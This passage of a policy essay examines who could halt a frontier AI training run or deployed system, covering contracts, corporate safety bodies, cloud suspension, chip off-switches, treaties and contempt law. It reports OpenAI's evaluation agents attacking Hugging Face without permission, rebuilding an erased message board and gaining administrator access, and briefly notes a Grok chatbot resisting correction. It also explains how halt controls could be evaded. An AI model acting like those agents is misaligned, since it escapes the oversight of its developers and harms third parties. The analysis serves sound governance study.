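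Under the plan, a concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. That power would cover only a short published list of actions: starting a large training run, releasing a highly capable model, or letting agents out of a closed test environment.

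The list covers starting a run but not continuing one. If a run began with the supervisor's consent and its results became alarming on day 40, the contract would need another clause to stop it. Escalation would also have to be quick, because three week-long steps would take 21 of the remaining 50 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend.

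Supervision by agreement has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank. Expulsion was presumably a serious threat because a bank needed somewhere to settle its payments. AI developers do not need to belong to any comparable association, and the independent body in the proposal does not exist yet.

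A contract "binds least when it matters most", according to the proposal. A developer that could lose years of work to a stop can withdraw from the agreement, restructure itself, or move the work to a country the agreement does not cover. The first developer to sign might also fall behind those that had not, so the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined.

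Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 90-day run has signed such a contract. The independent body orders it to stop on day 40, but the run continues, and the body sues on day 41. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, but the body has lost nothing. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but that sum would have to exceed the $100 million cost of stopping to change the developer's mind. American courts often refuse to enforce such a sum if it looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

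An injunction, a court order to stop, would be more useful, because a developer that defied it would be in contempt. A judge might grant one within days if the contract was clear, but might also hesitate to idle machines worth $2 million a day over a danger that experts dispute. So even with a private right to say no, the supervisor would have to persuade a judge, as Commerce would under Anthropic's draft bill.

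Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business. An insurer, for example, could cancel cover for a developer that ignored an order to stop. But commercial policies commonly require about 30 days' notice of cancellation, so the cover would last until around day 71, and a developer with enough cash could finish the run uninsured. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such pressure to restrain only willing developers, and want a law to bind the others.

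Amodei now also wants a law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, which leaves the decision with the company.

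### A committee and a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit, but only OpenAI's has the power to halt.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
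| Who can remove them or change their powers | The Foundation's board | A large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust's terms |
| What it can halt | The release of a model | Nothing directly, but it can elect a majority of the company's directors |
| Recorded halts | Its chair has declined to say | None to record, since it has no halt power |

The committee's power appears in documents from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company under the Foundation's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to accept the plan first. Under Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its stated power does not extend to training or internal use.

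The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Almost every other Foundation director, including Altman, sat on both, so most of the people who could reshape the committee also ran the company it was supposed to restrain. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish whether anyone has used or tested a stop. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't see whether the committee has halted releases and OpenAI's managers have obeyed, which would be good evidence that the power works.

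If the managers refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board acted more directly in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, itself. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Like the Justicia of Aragon, they probably had the legal authority to act but lacked the cooperation they needed to enforce their decision.

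Delaying one model would provoke much less anger than dismissing a popular chief executive, and some employees might welcome it. The attorneys general could also go to court if OpenAI broke the terms of its reorganisation. The committee is therefore in a stronger position to halt a release than the 2023 board was to dismiss the chief executive, provided its members are willing to use the power.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make them more willing to accept a loss. But to stop a training run, they would have to elect directors willing to overrule the managers and then wait for those directors to act, which might take longer than the run. A costly halt would also give shareholders a reason to rewrite the trust, and a large enough majority of them can do so without the trustees' consent.

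### Certificates that a developer can lose

Another approach is to offer the developer a legal benefit and withdraw it if the developer refuses to cooperate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and it would protect a developer from tort lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its model.

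Ball wants to regulate companies rather than individual models, so a certifier could examine research practices and models that a developer used only internally. This would let it see parts of training that many legal regulators cannot. If the developer ignored its objection to a training run, the certifier could withdraw the certificate. The run would continue, but people harmed by customers' misuse could then sue the developer.

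Whether that is enough depends on what the protection is worth. Suppose the hypothetical developer sees a 2 per cent chance each year that misuse of the models it already sells will lead to a $10 billion judgment against it. The protection is worth $200 million a year on average. If the developer defies the halt and loses its certificate from day 40 to day 90, it gives up about $27 million of protection, which is less than the $100 million that stopping would cost. If it cannot be certified again for a year, it gives up $200 million, and stopping is cheaper.

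The threat is weakest against a developer that keeps its most capable model to itself, because customers cannot misuse a model they do not have. Competition between certifiers could also make the threat ineffective. Ball wants several certifiers so that different approaches can compete, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to stop a developer that loses its certificate from quickly obtaining another from a more lenient certifier. Even if a private regulator survived a constitutional challenge, it would still be withdrawing a benefit rather than ordering a halt.

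California's SB 813 offered much the same bargain. As introduced in 2025, it let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. AB 1405, a related bill from the same session, originally required auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which people could report misconduct. Enrolment might make auditors more careful, but it gives them no power over developers. In a scheme like SB 813's, that power comes from the legal defence. Without it, a developer that lost its certificate would suffer mainly in reputation, unless its insurers or customers insisted on certification.

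### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord could spread auditors and safety committees to developers that had not promised them before, but the commitments as reported do not give an auditor the power to halt anything.

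The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory dismissed its auditor the day after an unwelcome finding, neither the auditor nor the government could sue to enforce the promise. The auditor could perhaps publish its objections, but only if its contract with the company allowed that.

Signatories do have a reason to keep their word, because the government can punish them in other ways. A company that embarrassed the president by breaking the accord might receive an export order like the one Anthropic received in June, or lose a government contract. This pressure depends entirely on what the White House wants, so it would not help an auditor stop a training run that the president wanted finished.

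## Who could cut off a developer that refuses to stop?

An auditor with no legal power cannot stop a developer determined to finish its training run, but a cloud company can if the developer rents its machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of controlling AI through hardware and rated suspending a cloud customer as usable now. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms, and a law could require them to do so when an overseer orders it.

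### From the order to the stopped machines

The order first has to identify the right machines. If the overseer knows which cloud company the developer rents from, that company's billing records will probably show which machines to stop. A developer that rents through a shell company is harder to find, so Ansari also considers rules requiring cloud companies to check who owns and runs their large customers, as banks must.

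Software can help by recognizing a training run from its power use and network traffic. In tests that Ansari cites, it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software is equally accurate for training runs and other jobs. It will flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, such as climate simulations. A flag might justify asking the customer about a job, but hardly shutting it down. No one has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

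The cloud company must then confirm that the order is genuine. Perez warns that someone could impersonate an authorized official, and a forged order that idled a competitor's cluster for a week would be worth a lot of money. The company needs a way to verify the sender's identity and authority, and staff who can do so at night. It also needs legal protection for obeying, because it may otherwise delay for a day while its lawyers work out whether the customer can sue.

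The developer should not get advance notice of the order, because a connection of ten gigabits a second can copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. The cloud company should lock the developer's accounts before it stops the job, and the developer should get its hearing afterwards.

Before another customer gets the machines, the provider has to save the latest checkpoint and the logs where the developer cannot alter them. If the halt turns out to be a mistake, the developer can resume from the checkpoint. Without it, the developer would have to repeat weeks of work, which would cost $80 million in rent in the day-40 example. The logs show what the run was doing. Perez found that the AI Kill Switch Act was the only proposal to require preserving weights and telemetry, the system's automatic record of its activity. He also points out that cutting the power can corrupt the logs.

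Finally, someone has to confirm that the run has stopped. The cloud provider can show that the job has ended and that the chips are idle or in use by another customer, but the developer could have restarted the run with another provider. Each provider's records cover only its own customers, and nobody combines them, so the overseer would also have to send the developer's name to the other large cloud companies.

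### Owned machines, split runs and bystanders

Ansari notes that cutting off cloud customers does not affect machines a developer owns. Google, for example, trains its models largely in its own data centres, so an order to the operator would go to the developer itself. The power company could still disconnect the building, but that would also stop every other service running there, and large data centres have backup generators.

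Even a separate cloud company may have reasons to protect the developer. Amazon, for example, would lose business and hurt its own investment by cutting off Anthropic. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed making cloud companies legally liable for dangerous AI agents on their hardware, which would give them a financial reason to act. Penalties can be large enough to matter to such companies. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the $1.3 billion fine the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly.

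A developer could also split its run among several providers, so that each saw only a moderately large customer. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data and need very fast links. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind have since reduced the link capacity required about a hundredfold. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. This does not show that a frontier developer could do the same, since a trillion-weight model is a hundred times larger. Still, an overseer should not count on finding the whole run in one building. Providers could count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. This would catch a split run only if they pooled their counts, and a provider abroad might refuse.

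Voluntary cooperation among many companies has partly worked before. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". That limit may be tolerable when every member wants to stop a worm, but it is much less tolerable when one member earns $2 million a day from the customer it is asked to cut off.

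The order can also affect the wrong people. If a developer trains a new model and runs an older one from the same cloud account, the order should name the training job, not the account. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorizing payments. A customer cut off because of a software error has a good claim to compensation, and a fund to pay such claims would make providers less nervous about acting quickly.

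### Perez's emergency power over infrastructure

Perez proposes a law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order the companies that control the system's infrastructure to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These companies could include cloud providers, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

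Perez would limit the power. An order would have to state its reasons and disrupt other users as little as possible. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also have to state the conditions for resuming the activity and who could certify that they had been met. The affected companies could get a prompt review, and Perez considers the Kill Switch Act the closest American model for this. Under that bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and the secretary must answer within five days, but the halt stays in force in the meantime.

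Perez wrote the proposal for AI agents already at work, and it would need changes to cover training. It refers to "agentic activity", which a training run may not be, and the danger from an unfinished model is seldom imminent. Perez also says that such orders presuppose a plan, made before deployment, that binds every company needed to stop the system. For a training run, the companies would have to agree on the plan before the run began. California's vetoed 2024 bill came closer, since it covered training and would have required some operators of computing clusters to be able to shut them down.

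### Chips that stop without permission

Another approach is to make the chips require permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each AI chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and does no work. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops when none are left. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

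An overseer with the key can therefore halt a chip by doing nothing. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and in an unknown place. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. A government that had the chips would be harder to stop.

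The halt could take days. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down chips by accident. If the authority decided to halt a run just after issuing a licence for three days' work, the run could continue for three more days. Shorter licences would speed up the halt but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

The blocks also check only whether a chip has permission, not what it is computing, so the authority would need to know which chips were training the forbidden model. The developer could also move the work to other chips with valid licences. Refusing to license any of the developer's chips would prevent this, but would also stop its existing services.

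| Control | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud customer | Routine commercial practice | Any effect on machines the developer owns | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognizes training | 95 per cent accuracy in tests | Good evidence that it works against disguise | Currently deployable if customers cooperate |
| Inspecting data centres | Established methods from other industries | Continuous coverage | Currently deployable |
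| Off-switches in the chip | Detailed designs | A working prototype | Requires research and development |
| Runs that start only if several parties sign | A concept | A prototype, and rules for signatories who do not answer | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If they began now, the controls would become widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in data centres would never contain Petrie's blocks.

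A software version could arrive sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adding a licence check to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs them, and estimate that this would take less than a year of research. Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock in a similar way. In one design Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, the last 50 days of work in the day-40 example would take nearly 14 years.

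Firmware is easier to tamper with than circuits, and owners can refuse the update. A developer in a dispute with its overseer would have good reason to refuse. The method is more promising if a law requires the update well before any dispute, when the developer has no particular reason to resist.

### Who should hold the keys?

An overseer that holds the signing key can stop a training run without needing anyone to obey it, so it has gained some operational control, although it cannot start or change a run. It could also ask for favours in return for renewing a developer's licence. A developer that needs a new licence every few days is in a weak position to refuse, so the overseer could in practice use its halt power to direct which models the developer builds.

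According to Petrie, anyone who stole the key could license any chip that relied on it, and destroying every copy would permanently disable those chips. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

With five key-holders, the number of signatures required for a licence determines how hard it is to halt.

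| Signatures required | Refusals needed to halt | Keys a thief must steal | Key-holders who can be absent without stopping the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If the chips needed all five signatures to keep running, bribing one holder would be enough to stop them, as with the Polish veto. Requiring only one signature would make a halt almost impossible, because any holder friendly to the developer could keep the chips running. Three of five is a reasonable compromise, but three absences would still have the same effect as three refusals. When Austria's constitutional court lost its quorum in 1933, the government escaped review, whereas a group of key-holders that lost its quorum would shut down computers even if nobody wanted to halt them.

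The group could avoid this by renewing licences automatically and voting only on refusals. Absences would then do no harm, but whoever ran the automatic system could be bribed or hacked. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list who should control an off-switch as an open research question. They also ask how to secure it against human hackers and against an AI system that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

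Several of the proposals Ansari reviews would give the keys to governments and require all or most of them to approve a licence. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that foreigners can turn off, and calls this objection political rather than technical. The objection seems serious, because a country that ran its hospitals and banks on such chips would give the key-holders a way to coerce it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

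### A developer in another country

An American order to an American cloud company does not bind a data centre in a country whose government supports the developer. The 2023 overview proposed a shared off-switch for the United States, Britain, China and others but left open who would operate it, and later plans are more specific.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue licences. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Cloud companies and data centres would need one if their machines could exceed 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes roughly a hundred H100s. At that speed a training run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the plan would cover sites far too small to train such a model alone. This should make it harder to split a run among small data centres.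 The plan would also cover developers that own their machines, although the regulator would still rely on a threat to the developer itself.

An AI Safety Board in each country could order the shutdown of models and applications. A developer that broke the plan's prohibitions could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution. But each board would have authority only in its own country, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies could decline to create a board.

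Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" would add controls to the chips themselves. A national regulator or treaty body would limit how much computing each chip could do before its owner needed a new licence, and could refuse renewal if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. A worldwide register of chips would also let inspectors compare a data centre's chips with its owner's declaration. This is the only one of these plans that could stop a run abroad without the local government's help, but it depends on hardware that nobody has built or firmware that a hostile owner could tamper with.

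*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The ban would apply to new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted computing and is no longer near the frontier. Because the treaty is mostly a standing prohibition, nobody would have to find that a particular run was dangerous before stopping it.

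Each government would enforce the ban in its own territory. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. No one could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because reliable remote checks do not yet exist. Governments would also rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, partly because the treaty would restrict research that could make powerful models cheaper to train.

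| Arrangement | Who could halt | How others would check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | A national AI Safety Board | Hardware tracking, customer checks and licence conditions | Loss of licences, deletion of systems, prosecution |
| Pause button | A national regulator or treaty body | Chip register, audits, and inspections at short notice | Disabled chips, loss of supplies, sanctions |
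| MIRI researchers' treaty | Each government at home; the coalition against others | Inspectors at monitored facilities, and intelligence | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Nuclear treaty and agency | The plant's operator or government | Inspectors, cameras, samples and material accounts | Loss of nuclear assistance; possible Security Council sanctions |

Both the pause-button paper and the draft treaty use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting material from their power stations and laboratories. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit it with uncovering undeclared Iranian enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. But the IAEA has neither operational control of plants nor the power to halt them. It reports what it finds, and the UN Security Council may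 then impose sanctions.

North Korea shows how slow enforcement can be. The IAEA found discrepancies in the country's declarations in the 1990s. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test. A training run lasts months, so it might finish before an AI agency with the same powers had completed its report.

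Ansari nevertheless thinks the IAEA sets the right standard for chips. Hardware that no government could break into may be impossible to build, but if hardware showed signs of tampering, other countries would know something was wrong. This warning helps only if they can respond in time. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk by letting countries keep their AI chips in monitored facilities. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run quickly. If it had neither the chips nor the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more.

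A breach by the United States or China would be the hardest case. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto sanctions against itself. The treaty's Executive Council has only two members, so the other would be the violator's rival. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The treaty also commits its members to a dispute-settlement process meant to avoid unnecessary action of this kind. Disruption might mean cutting off a small country's supply of chips and spare parts, but against a nuclear power with its own chip factories it could mean sabotage or an attack on a data centre, which might start a war.

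## What can an order achieve when the developer cannot stop its own system?

Cutting off chips or cloud accounts can deal with a developer that could stop its system but refuses. Another developer might obey an order at once, but its model could keep running anyway. The developer may have published the weights or had them stolen, a customer may be running the system on the customer's own machines, or the developer may not know that its agents are doing anything wrong.

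### Copies outside the developer's reach

If people have downloaded 5,000 copies of a model before an overseer orders a halt, the developer can still take down its own file, close its own service and stop issuing updates. But it probably doesn't know who most of the holders are.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated July's attack on its systems. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. An order to GLM-5.2's developer would not have stopped Hugging Face's copy. That was fortunate in this case, but such an order would not have stopped an attacker's copy either.

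Perez describes how courts have handled a similar problem with information online. In *Google Spain* (2014), the European Court of Justice required search engines to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the page itself stayed up. An overseer could likewise order the few sites where most people download models to take down a particular model. A 2025 US law gives online platforms 48 hours to take down an intimate image after a valid request and requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A site could also find identical copies of a model, but training the model a little further produces a different file, which Perez notes may be hard to recognize.

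Courts can also make orders against people they cannot name. The English High Court did so in *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011) to stop the spread of intimate images from a missing phone. A similar order covering stolen model weights would give hosting sites a reason to refuse to host them, but it would not stop a thief from running the model privately.

### Systems that customers run

If a customer's agent sends every step to the developer's servers, the developer can halt it by refusing its requests. But if a bank has licensed the weights and runs the model in its own data centre, the developer can only revoke the licence and ask the bank to stop. The overseer then also needs the power to order the bank to stop.

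The AI Kill Switch Act would seldom allow an order against a company other than the developer. The text prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives covers only companies that offer a model to others, so a bank that used a model only for its own business would not be covered, although a cloud company that resold the model might be. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith similarly says that the bill targets frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models.

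The developer would have to tell operators and users about a halt order where practicable, but the bill would not require the bank to act on that notice. The developer could add a contract term requiring the bank to stop whenever the developer passed on an overseer's order. According to TechTarget, some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors.

### Agents that the developer has lost track of

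OpenAI could have ended the evaluation during which its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not know about the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

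Hugging Face ended the intrusion. The agents' last action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That was about eight weeks after the first signs in May.

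Without knowing whose agents were responsible, an overseer could at most have ordered every frontier developer to pause its cyber tests and check its logs. It could have done so only after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and the order would have paused tests at several companies that had done nothing wrong. The best opportunity to intervene was the alert on 27 June, but the overseer would have had to see it and take it more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did.

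Partial measures did not last either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI erased the message board its agents were using to communicate, and that the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. Axios reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure on 19 July. Operational control depends partly on who holds the credentials, so a developer in that position can no longer be sure that its shutdown commands will work.

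The account of the early signs comes mainly from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review did not cover the decision to let the evaluation continue in June.

### When inability is a defence

A US court can hold a developer that disobeys its order in civil contempt, and fine the company or jail its officers until they comply. It will not do this if they can't comply. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a court had ordered the president of two companies to give the tax authority their records. He swore that he did not have them, but refused to answer questions about it. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding because he had produced no proper evidence that he could not comply. It also said that a court "will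 not be blind to evidence that compliance is now factually impossible", since there is then no reason to continue with civil contempt.

A developer that claimed it could not stop its system would need evidence, such as download records showing that other people held copies and logs showing that its own servers had stopped. If the logs were incomplete, or its agents had tampered with them, the developer might be unable to prove its defence even if it were true.

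The developer would also have to raise its inability to comply in time. Rylander could argue that he was unable to comply by the time of the contempt hearing, but not that he had already lacked the records when the court made its order, because he should have said so then. A developer facing a court order to recall a published model should therefore tell the judge before the order is made that it cannot reach the copies. If an official had ordered the halt first, as several current proposals allow, the developer would presumably raise its inability when the government asked a court to enforce the official's order.

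A court might order a developer to keep a model offline, only for the developer to publish the weights that night. The developer cannot undo the release, but it caused its own inability to comply. The majority in *Rylander* did not say whether that matters. Justice Marshall, dissenting, read the earlier cases as excusing anyone who cannot comply now, even someone who could have complied earlier and wrongly failed to. Some lower courts nevertheless reject inability as a defence when the defendant caused the inability.

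A developer that publishes its weights to defeat an order has less room to plead inability in criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. The Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, an archived manual for prosecutors, treats inability as a complete defence if it is in good faith, and publishing weights to defeat an order would hardly qualify. But a developer that lawfully published the same weights a year before the order has not disobeyed it. The court can make the developer remove its own copy and help hosting sites find others, but it can do little more.

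### How often are the means to stop missing?

Perez's study of AI incidents gives a rough idea of how often the technical means to stop a system are missing, and how often the authority to stop it is missing. The study drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently coded the incidents, recording what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled most disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided those involving agents or physical harm himself.

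In about 80 per cent of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores are 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez points out that this adjustment lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Even so, the judgements about feasibility are fairly unreliable.

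Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. The 972 include harms that were over in seconds, such as a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, because withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by their own decision, agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers made 34, and technical cut-offs built into the system accounted for the other 32.

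In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology. The table sorts those 632 incidents by type of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted.

| Harm or system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
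|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that do not act as agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |

The last row is only weak evidence that an oversight body with a new legal power over agents would often find nothing to switch off. Of those 30 incidents, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to conclude much about systems like OpenAI's. Perez found only two cases in the whole set of agents resisting being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and an episode in which the Grok chatbot resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

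The number of legal gaps is large partly because of a coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, although he accepts that no one can reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who gave more weight to the technology would count many of these cases as technical gaps instead. Two language models can also agree on a wrong classification. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

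The database is a limited sample. It depends on public reports, so it will usually omit cases where a stop quietly prevented any harm. It also records harm from deployed systems, so it provides almost no evidence of how easily a developer could halt a training run.

### A shutdown capability that exists before the order

If inability is a defence, a legislature that wants halt orders to work has to require developers to be able to stop their systems before any order is issued. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred a developer from starting to train a large model until it could carry out a full shutdown. The duty would have covered the training run, the finished model and versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer that had published its weights would have complied if it could shut down its own copies.

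The AI Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary require covered companies to remain able to carry out the steps it lists for emergency orders, from suspending particular accounts to shutting a model down. Those steps do not include stopping a training run, and the bill does not specify whether "shut down" covers copies that other people hold. If the term does cover them, no covered company could publish a model's weights and still comply. A court would probably want clearer wording before it read such a ban into the bill. The bill mentions how developers make weights available only as a factor for the secretary to consider when deciding which companies and models to cover.

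The bill also has no provision for testing. The secretary would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, and the government would have to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The first test of the switch could therefore be an emergency. To avoid this, the secretary could require drills in the rules. Drills during training would be cheap, because developers already restart runs from checkpoints when hardware fails. Stopping the earlier example's $2-million-a-day run for an hour would waste about $83,000 in rent. For a model with customers, the developer could practise moving them to an older version.

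A drill should also test whether the developer notices that something is wrong. An examiner could plant signs of a misbehaving agent in the developer's logs and time how long the staff take to trace it. OpenAI might have failed such a test in June even with a perfect off-switch. Perez would extend the duty beyond the developer to every place where someone can halt an agent, including the bank running a model in its own data centre.

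Drills don't help once a model's weights are public. An overseer that wants to be able to halt a model has to prevent or delay its publication, which hurts users like Hugging Face, who needed a model that no vendor's safeguards could block. Delaying publication until outsiders have tested the model would hurt those users less than a ban. But if someone discovered a dangerous ability a year after release, the overseer still couldn't recall the copies.

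## When should a body halt, and who may overrule it?

An overseer with a working off-switch still has to decide when to use it. A halt costs money whether or not the danger turns out to be real, and it may come too late to prevent all of the harm. The simplest rule compares average losses, using four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the danger is real (not, as in the earlier formula, the chance of collecting a fine)
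- *L*, the loss if the danger is real and nobody halts
- *e*, the share of that loss that a halt would still avert
- *C*, the cost of halting, to customers as well as the developer

Without a halt, the average loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*) + *C*, because the halt averts only part of the harm and costs *C* in any case. The halt is therefore worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

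Suppose a halt costs $2 billion and would avert 80 per cent of the loss. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the halt could save $80 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2.5 per cent. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the halt could save at most $800 million, so it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain.

A cheaper halt needs less justification. Idling the machines for the last 50 days of the 90-day training run described earlier costs $100 million in rent. If nothing else were at stake, a more than 12.5 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage would justify that halt. A fixed damage threshold of $1 billion, like the FRONTIER Act's, can therefore be too low for an expensive halt and too high for a cheap one.

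### The price of waiting for better evidence

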